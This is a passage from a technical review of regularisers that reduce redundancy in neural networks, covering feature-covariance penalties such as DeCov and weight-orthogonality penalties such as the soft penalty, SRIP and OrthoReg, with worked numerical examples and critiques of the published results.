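Doubling the batch size roughly halves the noise. The same issue arose earlier in deep canonical correlation analysis (deep CCA), which trains two networks to give highly correlated outputs for two views of the same object. *Stochastic Optimization for Deep CCA via Nonlinear Orthogonal Iterations* (2015) describes a finding that training stalls at a poor result when batches are too small, but converges quickly above a certain size, which varies between datasets. *On Deep Multi-View Representation Learning* (2016) explains that the deep CCA objective is a nonlinear function of the covariances, so its average over batches differs from its value on the full dataset. DeCov is also nonlinear, because it squares the covariances, but it should be less fragile since it does not invert covariance matrices, a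 step that magnifies errors in small eigenvalues.

Another way to reduce the noise is to average over past batches. If $C_t$ is the matrix from batch $t$, Chang and colleagues compute

$$A_t=\alpha A_{t-1}+C_t,\qquad c_t=\alpha c_{t-1}+1,\qquad \bar C_t=\frac{A_t}{c_t}$$

and penalise the off-diagonal entries of $\bar C_t$. With $\alpha=0.9$, for example, the noise eventually falls as much as if they averaged 19 batches equally. For the 512 independent features, this would cut the expected squared penalty from 1,014 to about 53. The older matrices come from earlier versions of the network, however, so the average can lag behind the current features. The gradient also passes only through the current batch, which makes up a tenth of the average when $\alpha=0.9$, so $\lambda$ may need to be larger.

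Chang and colleagues also replace the squares with absolute values. The gradient of a square shrinks as a correlation approaches zero, while that of an absolute value stays the same size. But noise often gives a small correlation the wrong sign, and an absolute value then pushes it in the wrong direction at full strength. This may be why the two changes worked best together. On CIFAR-10, each alone improved on DeCov's accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points, and both together by 0.8.

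### Computing the penalty more cheaply

Calculating $C$ takes about $Nd^2$ multiplications, roughly as many as passing the batch through a fully connected layer with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs. This is practical for 512 features, but with 8,192 features $C$ has 67 million entries.

When features outnumber examples, there is an exact shortcut. Put the deviations in a matrix $\tilde H$ with one row per example, and let $K=\tilde H\tilde H^\top$, the $N\times N$ matrix of inner products between examples. Then

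$$\|C\|_F^2=\frac{\|K\|_F^2}{N^2}$$

Calculating $K$ takes about $N^2d$ multiplications, 64 times fewer than calculating $C$ when $N=128$ and $d=8{,}192$. In the worked example, the squared entries of $K$ add up to 44, and $44/16=2.75$. The squared variances total 2.25, and subtracting them leaves 0.5. Half of that is 0.25, as before.

*Kernel VICReg for Self-Supervised Learning in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space* (2025) also uses an $N\times N$ matrix, but can replace the inner products between examples with nonlinear similarity measures. It takes the square root of the summed squares so that gradients do not vanish when correlations are small. However, it subtracts the diagonal of the $N\times N$ matrix, whose entries correspond to examples rather than features. With ordinary inner products, the penalty therefore still includes the feature variances and can be positive even when the features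 are uncorrelated.

In a convolutional layer, each channel produces a map of activations. Zhu and colleagues treat the positions in each map as extra examples, because treating them as separate features would make $C$ much larger. The size of $C$ then depends only on the number of channels. But positions in the same image are not independent, which can produce very large covariances and unstable updates. To limit the effect of large covariances, Zhu and colleagues replace $x^2$ with $2\delta|x|-\delta^2$ for any covariance $x$ where $|x|$ exceeds a threshold $\delta$, so the penalty grows linearly beyond $\delta$.

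They also avoid calculating the loss. Its gradient has a simple formula, so their code adds the gradient directly during backpropagation. They timed one forward and backward pass of a vision transformer with the penalty in 12 places, using an A100 GPU and a batch of 128 images. The pass took 0.223 seconds without the penalty, 1.427 seconds with a naive implementation and 0.245 seconds with the direct gradient. The direct gradient reduced the added time from more than five times the original pass to about 10% of it.

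In *Learning Decorrelated Representations Efficiently Using Fast Fourier Transform*, Shigeto, Shimbo and colleagues (2023) penalise sums of covariances instead of individual ones, so computation grows as $Nd\log d$ rather than $Nd^2$. With the features arranged in a ring, one sum covers all pairs of neighbours, another all pairs two places apart, and so on. The fast Fourier transform can compute these sums without forming $C$.

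Covariances with opposite signs can cancel in these sums, so the penalty can miss them. Suppose four features are arranged in a ring, with covariances of 0.5 between features 1 and 2, −0.5 between features 2 and 3, and zero for all other pairs. All the sums are zero, so the penalty is zero. If features 2 and 3 swap places, features 1 and 2 are no longer adjacent, and the sum over neighbours becomes −0.5. Shigeto and colleagues therefore shuffle the features randomly for every batch. They can also divide the features into blocks and compute separate sums for each pair of blocks, which takes more computation but allows less cancellation. With 8,192 features, their method trained 1.2 times as fast as Barlow Twins, a self-supervised method that penalises individual correlations, when the rest of the network was a ResNet-50, and 2.2 times as fast when it was the smaller ResNet-18.

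For supervised training, *Weak-SIGReg* (Akbar, 2026) multiplies the features by a new random projection matrix on each batch, reducing 1,024 features, for example, to 64 random mixtures. It then penalizes the distance between the mixtures' covariance matrix and the identity. This avoids computing the full $1{,}024\times1{,}024$ matrix, and because the target includes unit variances, shrinking the activations toward zero no longer minimizes the penalty. A batch of 128 is also large enough for the $64\times64$ matrix to have full rank. The approximation is imperfect because random mixtures of uncorrelated features are slightly correlated.

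Demirel, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *λ-JEPA*, use a penalty based on the determinant of the covariance matrix in self-supervised learning. Apart from a term that keeps the means near zero and a small constant for numerical stability, it adds up

$$\frac12\left(v-\log v-1\right)$$

over the eigenvalues $v$. Each term is zero at $v=1$ and grows without limit as $v$ approaches zero, so losing any direction of variation is very costly. Without the small constant, however, the penalty is infinite whenever features outnumber examples, because some eigenvalues are then exactly zero. In that case, Demirel and colleagues apply the penalty to lower-dimensional slices of the features.

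### Other measures of redundancy

In the worked example, unit 3 outputs 2 when unit 2 outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Unit 3 is therefore completely redundant given unit 2, but their covariance is zero and DeCov misses the dependence. Other measures give different results for the same batch. Suppose inputs 1 and 2 belong to class A, and inputs 3 and 4 to class B:

| Pair | Covariance | Covariance within class A | Covariance within class B | WLD-Reg similarity ($\gamma=1$) |
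|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Units 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Units 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.47 |

The columns for the two classes show the quantities in Choi and Rhee's class-wise covariance penalty, cw-CR. For each class $k$ with examples $S_k$ in the batch, they calculate

$$c_{ij}^k=\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{n\in S_k}(h_i^n-\mu_i^k)(h_j^n-\mu_j^k)$$

where $\mu_i^k$ is the mean of unit $i$ within the class. The penalty adds up the squares of these covariances over all classes and pairs of units, and divides by the number of classes and of pairs.

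Choi and Rhee wanted to reduce the overlap between the activations of different classes. Their penalty, cw-CR, also avoids a conflict between DeCov and classification, since features that predict the same label well have to be correlated. In the example, unit 1 indicates the class perfectly, and its covariance with unit 2 comes entirely from the difference between the class means. DeCov penalises this pair, while cw-CR does not. The covariances of units 2 and 3 within the classes cancel over the whole batch, but cw-CR still penalises them because it squares each class's covariance separately.

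Covariances computed per class are noisier than those computed over the whole batch, because each class has fewer examples. A batch of 128 images from CIFAR-100 has on average only 1.28 images per class, and a class with a single image in the batch always has a covariance of zero. Choi and Rhee nevertheless found lower error with cw-CR than with DeCov on CIFAR-100.

*Regularizing Deep Neural Networks with an Ensemble-based Decorrelation Method* (2018) argues that DeCov decorrelates too much and prevents units from cooperating. Its alternative, EDM, divides a layer into groups, treats each group as a member of an ensemble, and penalises only the covariances between groups. A layer of 300 units split into 15 groups of 20 has 105 covariances between groups, compared with 44,850 between individual units. In convolutional networks, each pooled feature map counts as a group.

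On noisy MNIST digits, DeCov's test accuracy was 58.87%, compared with 81.85% without regularisation and 84.47% with EDM. This is the main evidence that DeCov decorrelates too much, but its training accuracy was also only 73.81%, which suggests $\lambda$ was too large. Lowering $\lambda$ towards zero brings back the unregularised network, so a well-chosen value should not do much worse than no penalty. The comparison therefore gives little support to the idea that units need to covary within groups.

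WLD-Reg replaces covariance with a similarity based on distance. Laakom and colleagues define the similarity of units $i$ and $j$ as

$$s_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\exp\left(-\gamma\,|h_i^n-h_j^n|\right)$$

where $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical units have a similarity of 1. The "Direct" variant penalises the sum of the similarities between different units. The "Det" variant puts them in a matrix $S$ and maximises its determinant, which is zero if two units are identical, and "Logdet" maximises the logarithm of the determinant.

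Laakom and colleagues object that DeCov depends on scale and compares only pairs of units. Their own similarity measure depends on scale in the opposite direction, since a network can reduce it by making activations larger. They add a penalty on the squared activations to discourage this, but the similarity still depends on scale. Because the measure is based on distance, it also misses the redundancy between units that differ only by a constant. If the constant is 3 and $\gamma=1$, their similarity is only 0.05.

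Although DeCov compares features in pairs, it also penalizes linear redundancy spread across many units. Suppose all features have unit variance. An exact copy of another unit adds 1 to the penalty. A unit that is a scaled sum of 100 uncorrelated units has a correlation of only 0.1 with each of them, but the squares of those correlations also add up to 1. The determinant in WLD-Reg combines all the similarities in a layer, though each similarity still compares only two units. Computing the determinant takes time that grows with $d^3$, but with the penalty on only the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, all three variants increased training time by less than 0.5%.

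To address nonlinear dependence, *Variance Covariance Regularization Enforces Pairwise Independence in Self-Supervised Representations* (2022) passes the features through a further nonlinear network, called a projector, and penalises the covariances of its outputs. In the example, a projector could subtract 1 from unit 2 and square the result, giving $(1,0,0,1)$. This has a covariance of −0.5 with unit 3, so the penalty would detect the dependence that DeCov misses. The method enforces independence only between pairs, so it would not rule out Schmidhuber's harder kind of redundancy, in which two units together determine a third that is independent of each one separately.

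## Penalties on weight orthogonality, computed per layer

An orthogonality penalty measures redundancy in a layer's weight vectors instead of its activations. It needs no training examples, so it avoids the sampling noise that affects DeCov. The standard version works as intended when a layer has at least as many inputs as units. If the layer has more units than inputs, its weight vectors cannot all be orthogonal, and the penalty no longer discourages exact copies. Convolutional layers also need a different version, because they apply the same filters at overlapping positions.

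### The soft penalty

Take a layer with $m$ inputs and $n$ units, and let the columns of an $m\times n$ matrix $W$ be the units' weight vectors $w_1,\dots,w_n$. The Gram matrix is then $W^\top W$. Bansal, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?*, use the name "soft orthogonality" for the squared distance between this matrix and the identity:

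$$L_{\text{soft}}=\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2=\sum_i\left(\|w_i\|^2-1\right)^2+2\sum_{i<j}\left(w_i^\top w_j\right)^2$$

The first sum pushes every weight vector towards unit length, and the second pushes each pair towards a right angle.

For the vectors $w_1=(1,0)$ and $w_2=(0.6,0.8)$ from the earlier example,

$$W^\top W-I=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.6\\0.6&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and the loss is $0.36+0.36=0.72$. The gradient is $4W(W^\top W-I)$. Its first column is $4\times0.6\,w_2=(1.44,1.92)$ and its second is $4\times0.6\,w_1=(2.4,0)$, so gradient descent moves each vector directly away from the other. Subtracting 0.05 times the gradient gives $(0.928,-0.096)$ and $(0.48,0.8)$. The angle between them widens from 53° to 65°, and the loss falls to 0.31. Both vectors also shrink slightly, to a length of 0.93, which the first sum corrects in later steps. Shrinking is not a way out here, as it is with DeCov, because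 setting both vectors to zero would raise the loss to 2.

The penalty is computed from the weights alone, so it is exact and does not depend on the batch. However, because it ignores the data, the features can still be correlated.

The penalty is used to stabilize training as well as to reduce redundancy. Xie, Xiong and Pu (2017), in *All You Need is Beyond a Good Init*, wanted to train very deep convolutional networks without the shortcut connections that such networks usually need. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by one weight matrix after another, so the signal can fade or explode over 100 layers. A square orthogonal matrix leaves the length of any vector unchanged. An improvement under this penalty may therefore come from more stable training rather than less redundant features.

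### Layers with more units than inputs

At most $m$ vectors in an $m$-dimensional space can be at right angles to each other. If a layer has more units than that, the penalty cannot reach zero. In terms of the eigenvalues $v_i$ of the Gram matrix, it equals

$$L_{\text{soft}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v_i-1)^2$$

The rank of $W^\top W$ is at most $m$, so at least $n-m$ of its eigenvalues are zero. Each of these adds 1 to the loss, so the loss cannot fall below $n-m$. For example, ResNet-50 contains layers that expand 64 channels to 256 using $1\times1$ filters, and the minimum loss for each is 192.

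The nonzero minimum is harmless in itself because a constant does not affect the gradient, but very different sets of weights can reach it. With three units and two inputs, the minimum is 1. Three vectors 120° apart, each of length 0.82, reach it. So do two orthonormal vectors and a zero vector, which leaves one unit useless. In *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, Le, Karpenko and colleagues (2011) point out that some weight vectors may become zero in this way, and they constrain the vectors' lengths to prevent it.

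Constraining the lengths does not rule out copies. Livezey, Bujan and Sommer (2016), in *Learning overcomplete, low coherence dictionaries with linear inference*, prove that when $n$ is a multiple of $m$ and all the vectors have unit length, some of the weights that minimise the squared penalty contain exact duplicates. Four units with two inputs are enough to show this:

| Four unit vectors | Squared penalty | Fourth-power penalty | Largest cosine |
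|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies each of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Spread evenly, 45° apart | 4 | 2 | 0.71 |

Rotating one orthogonal pair relative to the other changes some inner products but not the sum of their squares. Raising the entries of $W^\top W-I$ to the fourth power instead of squaring them penalises one large inner product more than several moderate ones, so it favours the evenly spread vectors.

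Livezey and colleagues also minimised both penalties numerically for 64 vectors in 32 dimensions, starting from two slightly noisy copies of an orthonormal set. The copies stayed almost aligned under the squared penalty but separated under the fourth-power penalty. Their application was unsupervised feature learning. In a supervised network, the task loss may separate copies, but the soft penalty does not help. In a wide layer, the soft penalty still stops the weight vectors from crowding into a few directions, since at the minimum they cover all $m$ input dimensions equally.

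Xie, Xiong and Pu suggest either avoiding such layers or dividing the units into groups of at most $m$ and making the vectors orthogonal only within each group. With 128 units and 64 inputs, this gives two groups of 64, and a unit in one group can still duplicate a unit in the other.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Orthogonality Regularization with Disentangled Norm in Training Deep CNNs*, penalise cosines and lengths separately, and exempt some pairs of units from the penalty on cosines. They first estimate how many pairs cannot avoid being similar. For 128 filters in a 64-dimensional space, they imagine 64 orthogonal filters, assign each of the other 64 at random to one of them, and count the pairs that end up in the same group. They then exempt that many of the actual pairs, half with the most positive cosines and half with the most negative, so the penalty leaves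 out the most redundant pairs.

### The double-sided penalty

Bansal and colleagues tried to solve the problem of shape by also penalising the rows of $W$:

$$L_{\text{double}}=\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2+\|WW^\top-I\|_F^2$$

Whatever the shape of the matrix, at least one of the two terms can reach zero. However, Le and colleagues had already proved that the terms differ only by a constant. The matrices $W^\top W$ and $WW^\top$ have the same non-zero eigenvalues, and the larger matrix just has more zeros, so

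$$\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2=\|WW^\top-I\|_F^2+n-m$$

The double-sided penalty is therefore twice the soft penalty minus a constant, so it has the same gradient as the soft penalty with $\lambda$ doubled.

This undermines Bansal and colleagues' explanation of their results. They found that the double-sided penalty often did worse than the soft one, and concluded that orthogonality helps between columns but not between rows. Since the two penalties push the weights in the same direction, the difference must come from the doubled strength or from chance. They also report that the double-sided penalty always did better than a "selective" one, which penalises only the side whose penalty can reach zero. But the selective penalty has the same gradient as the soft penalty, so at equal strength the two rankings contradict each other.

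*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026), which uses the soft penalty in networks that learn a sequence of tasks, notes that a rectangular matrix can have orthonormal rows or orthonormal columns, depending on its shape, but not both. Penalising the condition that the matrix can't satisfy does no harm if the penalty is squared.

### Mutual coherence and SRIP

The soft penalty adds up all departures from orthogonality, so many small ones can outweigh a single pair of nearly identical weight vectors. Two alternatives from Bansal and colleagues penalise only the largest departure.

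The mutual coherence of $W$ is the largest absolute cosine between any two of its columns. Bansal and colleagues approximate it with the largest absolute entry of $W^\top W-I$, which is 0.6 in the two-vector example. Unlike the soft penalty, mutual coherence distinguishes copies from evenly spread vectors, as the last column of the table above shows. But its gradient usually involves only one pair of units at each step, so a layer with many near-copies improves slowly. The approximation also doesn't divide by the vectors' lengths, and Bansal and colleagues observed that these sometimes strayed far from 1 during training.

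Their other alternative, SRIP (spectral restricted isometry property), penalises the largest relative change that $W$ makes to the squared length of any vector $z$:

$$L_{\text{SRIP}}=\sigma(W^\top W-I)=\max_{z\neq0}\left|\frac{\|Wz\|^2}{\|z\|^2}-1\right|=\max_i|v_i-1|$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. In the example the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are 1.6 and 0.4, so SRIP is 0.6.

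Computing all the eigenvalues would be slow, so Bansal and colleagues estimate the largest departure by power iteration. They start with a random vector $v$ and calculate

$$u\leftarrow(W^\top W-I)v,\qquad v\leftarrow(W^\top W-I)u,\qquad \sigma\approx\frac{\|v\|}{\|u\|}$$

Each multiplication enlarges the part of $v$ along the worst direction relative to the other parts. Suppose the departures are 0.6 and 0.3, and $v$ starts with equal parts in both directions. The estimate of the larger departure is 0.553 after one round and 0.597 after two. Bansal and colleagues use two rounds by default.

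When a layer has more units than inputs, SRIP cannot fall below 1. The matrix $W$ then maps a larger space to a smaller one, so it sends some non-zero direction $z$ to zero, and the ratio $\|Wz\|^2/\|z\|^2$ is 0 instead of 1. This minimum is more harmful than that of the soft penalty because it can remove the gradient. As long as every eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is below 2, the zero eigenvalues are the furthest from 1, so SRIP stays at exactly 1 and its gradient is zero. For example, three units with two inputs can include two identical weight vectors of length 0.99 without raising the penalty above 1. In practice, some gradient remains because power iteration only estimates SRIP, but that gradient comes from the error in the estimate. Penalising $\sigma(WW^\top-I)$ in such layers would remove the problem, so the choice between $W^\top W$ and $WW^\top$ matters for SRIP, unlike for the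 soft penalty.

The effect of a given $\lambda$ also depends on the penalty. If a layer has 512 units and every eigenvalue is 0.5 away from 1, the soft penalty is 128 and SRIP is 0.5. *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (2025) tested both on a learned transformation between representations. With penalty weights of 0.001 and 0.01, the results were close to those with no orthogonality constraint, and SRIP had less effect than the soft penalty. Neither penalty lets the user set how close to orthogonal the final matrix will be, since that depends on how strongly the other losses push it away from orthogonality.

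### OrthoReg

Rodríguez, Gonzàlez and colleagues (2016), in *Regularizing CNNs with Locally Constrained Decorrelations*, introduced OrthoReg, which penalises the angles between weight vectors and leaves their lengths alone. Its simpler "global" loss uses squared cosines:

$$C_{\text{global}}=\frac12\sum_{i\neq j}\cos^2(w_i,w_j)$$

This loss treats a cosine of −0.6 as being just as bad as 0.6. The "local" loss does not:

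$$C_{\text{local}}=\sum_{i\neq j}\log\left(1+e^{\kappa(\cos(w_i,w_j)-1)}\right)$$

Rodríguez and colleagues found that $\kappa=10$ worked well. (They write $\lambda$ for $\kappa$.) The slope of each loss with respect to the cosine indicates how hard it pushes a pair apart:

| Cosine | Slope of global loss | Slope of local loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
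| 0 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.000001 |

The local loss leaves negative cosines almost untouched, and it also does little to moderately positive ones. It acts mainly on near-copies.

Rodríguez and colleagues give a biological reason for sparing negative correlations, which they associate with inhibition and competition between neurons. They cite evidence that such correlations can raise the signal-to-noise ratio in the visual cortex. A more direct reason is that rectified linear units with weight vectors $w$ and $-w$ are never active on the same input (ignoring biases), and each carries information that the other loses. Without the nonlinearity, one output would be the negative of the other, and the second unit would be redundant.

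Leaving negative cosines unpenalized also lets wide layers have more weight vectors without penalty. At most $m$ vectors in $m$ dimensions can be mutually orthogonal, but an orthogonal set and its negatives give $2m$ vectors that are at least 90° apart. Rodríguez and colleagues found that the local loss separated weight vectors much better than the global loss in layers with more units than inputs, and gave lower error on MNIST.

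OrthoReg scales every weight vector to unit length, computes all the inner products with one matrix multiplication, and adds the resulting gradient to the task loss gradient. The gradient formula leaves out a term that would keep the lengths fixed. In the MNIST experiments, Rodríguez and colleagues therefore restored each vector's length after every step so that the penalty would change only the angles.

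They argue that penalising weights is far cheaper than penalising activations, and support this with counts of arithmetic operations for a batch of 128:

| | Network alone | DeCov | OrthoReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers of 1,024 units | $8.1\times10^8$ | $5.2\times10^{10}$ | $9.7\times10^9$ |
| ResNet-110 | $6.5\times10^{10}$ | $3.4\times10^{14}$ | $3.4\times10^8$ |

On ResNet-110, the count for DeCov is a million times the count for OrthoReg, but this comparison overstates DeCov's computation. DeCov's count for the smaller network equals $3\times128^2\times1{,}024^2$, as if the work grew with the square of the batch size. Computing a covariance matrix takes only about $Nn^2$ multiplications for $N$ examples, or $4\times10^8$ for the three layers together. By that count, DeCov would need fewer multiplications than OrthoReg on this network. In general, a Gram matrix takes about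 $mn^2$ multiplications, so in a fully connected layer it takes fewer than a covariance matrix only if the layer has fewer inputs than the batch has examples.

The count for ResNet-110 also seems to treat every position in a feature map as a separate feature. If each position is instead an extra example, as in the method of Zhu and colleagues, computing the covariances takes about $4\times10^9$ multiplications. That is still around ten times the count for OrthoReg, but much less than the network itself uses. Penalising weights therefore takes less computation than penalising features in convolutional networks, though by far less than a factor of a million.

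### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer with $c$ input channels slides $n$ filters over its input, each covering $k\times k$ positions in every channel. To apply any of the penalties above, researchers usually flatten each filter into a column of $k^2c$ numbers. For example, 128 filters of size $3\times3$ on 64 channels give a $576\times128$ matrix. If its columns are orthonormal, the filters are orthogonal to each other when applied to the same patch of the input.

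The layer also applies its filters to overlapping patches, so the soft penalty can be zero even when the convolution as a whole is far from orthogonal. Suppose a one-dimensional signal passes through a single filter $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The flattened matrix has one column of length 1, so the penalty is zero. Each output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs divided by $\sqrt2$, and consecutive outputs share an input. The convolution multiplies the constant signal $1,1,1,\dots$ by $\sqrt2$ and maps the alternating signal $1,-1,1,\dots$ to zero.

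Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks*, therefore compare each filter with every filter at every overlapping shift. If $f_j^{(t)}$ is filter $j$ shifted by $t$, and inner products count only the positions where two filters overlap, their penalty is

$$L_{\text{conv}}=\sum_{i,j}\sum_t\left(\langle f_i,f_j^{(t)}\rangle-\delta_{ij}^{t}\right)^2$$

where $\delta_{ij}^{t}$ is 1 when a filter meets itself without a shift, and 0 otherwise. In the example, the filter has an inner product of 0.5 with itself shifted one place in either direction, so the penalty is $0.25+0.25=0.5$. With $3\times3$ filters that move one position at a time, there are 25 shifts to check. Software can calculate all of them by convolving the filters with themselves.

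Qi, You and colleagues (2020) arrived at the same penalty in *Deep Isometric Learning for Visual Recognition* by asking when a convolution preserves inner products. Wang and colleagues found that the convolutional penalty increased training time by 9% for ResNet-34 on ImageNet, while the soft penalty on the flattened matrix increased it by 3%.

The convolutional penalty also places more restrictions on what a layer can compute. With a single channel, it rules out any filter that averages neighbouring values, like the one in the example. Such a filter creates redundancy between neighbouring positions rather than between units, and it is not obvious that removing this redundancy should reduce overfitting.

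Achour, Malgouyres and Mamalet (2021), in *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked out what the penalty guarantees. Most of their theorems assume that the image wraps around at its edges. The very large matrix $A$ maps the whole input image to the whole output, and the stride $s$ is the number of positions the filters move at a time. If $n\le cs^2$, the output is no larger than the input, and orthogonality means that the rows of $A$ are orthonormal. If $n>cs^2$, only the columns can be orthonormal. The penalty then has a minimum of $n-cs^2$, much like the $n-m$ of the soft penalty, and Achour and colleagues subtract this minimum so that a value of zero always means orthogonality.

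They prove that orthogonal convolutions exist for almost all commonly used layer shapes. One exception is the shortcut layer in ResNets that doubles the number of channels from $c$ to $2c$ using $1\times1$ filters and a stride of 2. Each of the $2c$ filters has only $c$ weights, so they cannot all be orthogonal.

Achour and colleagues also show that a small penalty implies a nearly orthogonal layer. For an output of $q\times q$ positions, the soft penalty on the smaller Gram matrix of $A$ equals $q^2L_{\text{conv}}$, so it can be computed from the filters alone instead of from a matrix that may have millions of rows. For a fixed $L_{\text{conv}}$, this soft penalty grows with image size, but a separate bound on the spectral norm does not. For 128 input channels and 128 filters of size $3\times3$ with a stride of 2, $L_{\text{conv}}=10^{-6}$ ensures that the layer lengthens no input by more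 than 1.7%.

The assumption about edges matters because most convolutional networks surround the image with zeros instead. Achour and colleagues prove that with this zero padding, a stride of 1 and an output the same size as the input, a layer can be exactly orthogonal only if its filters are zero everywhere except at the centre. Such a layer never combines neighbouring pixels. A penalty can still bring other filters close to orthogonality, which is an advantage over a strict constraint.

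### The conflict with weight decay

Weight decay pulls every weight vector towards zero, while the soft penalty pulls it towards unit length. Suppose the vectors are already orthogonal, the soft penalty has strength $\lambda$, and weight decay adds $\lambda_2W$ to the gradient. Ignoring the task loss, the two forces balance at a squared length of

$$\|w_i\|^2=1-\frac{\lambda_2}{4\lambda}$$

If $\lambda_2\ge4\lambda$, weight decay shrinks the vectors to zero. Weight decay conflicts with the orthogonality penalty only over the vectors' length, since multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the angles unchanged. Penalties on cosines, such as OrthoReg, avoid this conflict.

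Xie, Xiong and Pu replaced weight decay with the soft penalty. They also advised against using weight decay in layers with more units than inputs and the soft penalty in the rest, since this could prevent training from converging. Bansal and colleagues found that applying both penalties throughout training lowered the final accuracy. Dropping weight decay completely made training faster and steadier at first, but also lowered the final accuracy. They therefore changed the two strengths during training:

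| Epochs | $\lambda$ | $\lambda_2$ with soft or double-sided penalty | $\lambda_2$ with coherence or SRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 0.1–0.2 | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-8}$ |
| 20–50 | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-4}$ or $5\times10^{-4}$ | $10^{-8}$ |
| 50–70 | $10^{-4}$ | unchanged | $10^{-8}$ |
| 70–120 | $10^{-6}$ | unchanged | $10^{-8}$ |
| After 120 | 0 | unchanged | $10^{-8}$ |

Training on the CIFAR datasets lasted 200 or 300 epochs (passes through the training data). With the soft penalty and $\lambda_2=5\times10^{-4}$, the balancing squared length is 0.875 between epochs 20 and 50, and zero from epoch 50 onwards, when weight decay outweighs the soft penalty. With SRIP, both penalties are negligible for at least the last 80 epochs.

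Bansal and colleagues conjecture that orthogonal weights help most early in training and are too restrictive for the final adjustments. Removing the schedule raised SRIP's error on a wide ResNet by up to 0.9 percentage points, though the error stayed below that of the unregularised network. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, asked how they had chosen such "carefully sculpted" schedules and stressed that the choice must not depend on test accuracy. The schedule also makes it harder to attribute the gains to orthogonality, because the penalised networks differ from the originals in weight decay too.

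A schedule may not be necessary. Wang and colleagues trained on ImageNet with fixed values of $\lambda=0.01$ and $\lambda_2=10^{-4}$. With these values, the convolutional penalty and weight decay balance at a squared length of 0.9975, so weight decay hardly interferes with the penalty.

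## Orthogonal weights, uncorrelated features and exact constraints

Orthonormal weight vectors guarantee uncorrelated features only if the layer has no nonlinearity and its inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances. Orthogonal weights also make deep networks easier to train, so a gain from orthogonality is not evidence that redundancy was harmful. Researchers can also impose either property directly rather than through a penalty, using layers that whiten the features of each batch or training methods that keep the weight vectors orthonormal.

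### From weights to feature covariances

As before, let the columns of $W$ be the units' weight vectors. A layer with no nonlinearity computes $z=W^\top x$. If an input deviates from its mean by $e$, the output deviates by $W^\top e$. Averaging the products of these deviations gives the covariance matrix of the outputs:

$$C_z=W^\top S\,W$$

where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. If $S=cI$ for some number $c$, then $C_z=cW^\top W$, and any orthonormal weights give uncorrelated outputs. For every other $S$, some orthonormal weights give correlated outputs.

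For example, suppose two inputs have variance 1 and covariance 0.8:

| Weight vectors | Angle | Soft penalty | Output variances | Output correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | 90° | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.8 |
| $(0.71,0.71)$ and $(0.71,-0.71)$ | 90° | 0 | 1.8 and 0.2 | 0 |
| $(1.49,-0.75)$ and $(-0.75,1.49)$ | 143° | 16.2 | 1 and 1 | 0 |

The second pair points along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, the eigenvectors of $S$. The soft penalty is zero for both the first and second pairs, although only the second has uncorrelated outputs. The third pair whitens the inputs, but its weight vectors are far from orthogonal. Starting from this pair, gradient descent on the soft penalty alone would lead to the first pair and raise the output correlation from 0 to 0.8.

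### Correlations after rectification

Rectified linear units change correlations again. Suppose the input is a standard Gaussian, and two units have opposite weight vectors of unit length. Before the nonlinearity, their outputs are $z$ and $-z$, with a correlation of −1. After the nonlinearity, each output has a mean of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.40$ and a mean square of 0.5, so its variance is about $0.5-0.16=0.34$. The two units are never active together, so the product of their outputs is always zero and their covariance is about −0.16. The correlation is therefore $-0.16/0.34\approx-0.47$.

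The same calculation for other pairs of Gaussian outputs gives:

| Correlation before | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation after | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.43 | −0.47 |

Rectification roughly halves strong negative correlations but hardly changes strong positive ones. This supports OrthoReg's decision to leave negative cosines almost unpenalised.

A correlation of zero stays zero here only because uncorrelated Gaussian variables are also independent. Suppose instead that two units receive $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ equally often. These values are uncorrelated and have equal variances, but rectification turns them into $(1,0)$, $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$, which have a correlation of −1/3. So even orthonormal weights and whitened inputs don't guarantee uncorrelated activations.

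### Isometry

An isometry is a map that preserves inner products, and therefore lengths and angles. Square orthogonal matrices are isometries, and so are their transposes, which carry gradients backwards. Xie, Xiong and Pu used the soft penalty to stabilise very deep networks for this reason. A signal that shrinks by 10% at each of 50 layers keeps only 0.5% of its length, while one that grows by 10% at each layer ends up 117 times as long.

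A layer can be an isometry and still contain redundant units. For example, a layer with two inputs and three units, whose weight vectors are $(1/\sqrt2,0)$, $(1/\sqrt2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, maps an input $(a,b)$ to an output of squared length $a^2/2+a^2/2+b^2=a^2+b^2$. The layer therefore preserves every length, although two of its units are identical. Conversely, the whitening pair in the table above has uncorrelated outputs but stretches vectors along $(1,-1)$ by a factor of 2.24 and shrinks those along $(1,1)$ to 0.75 of their length.

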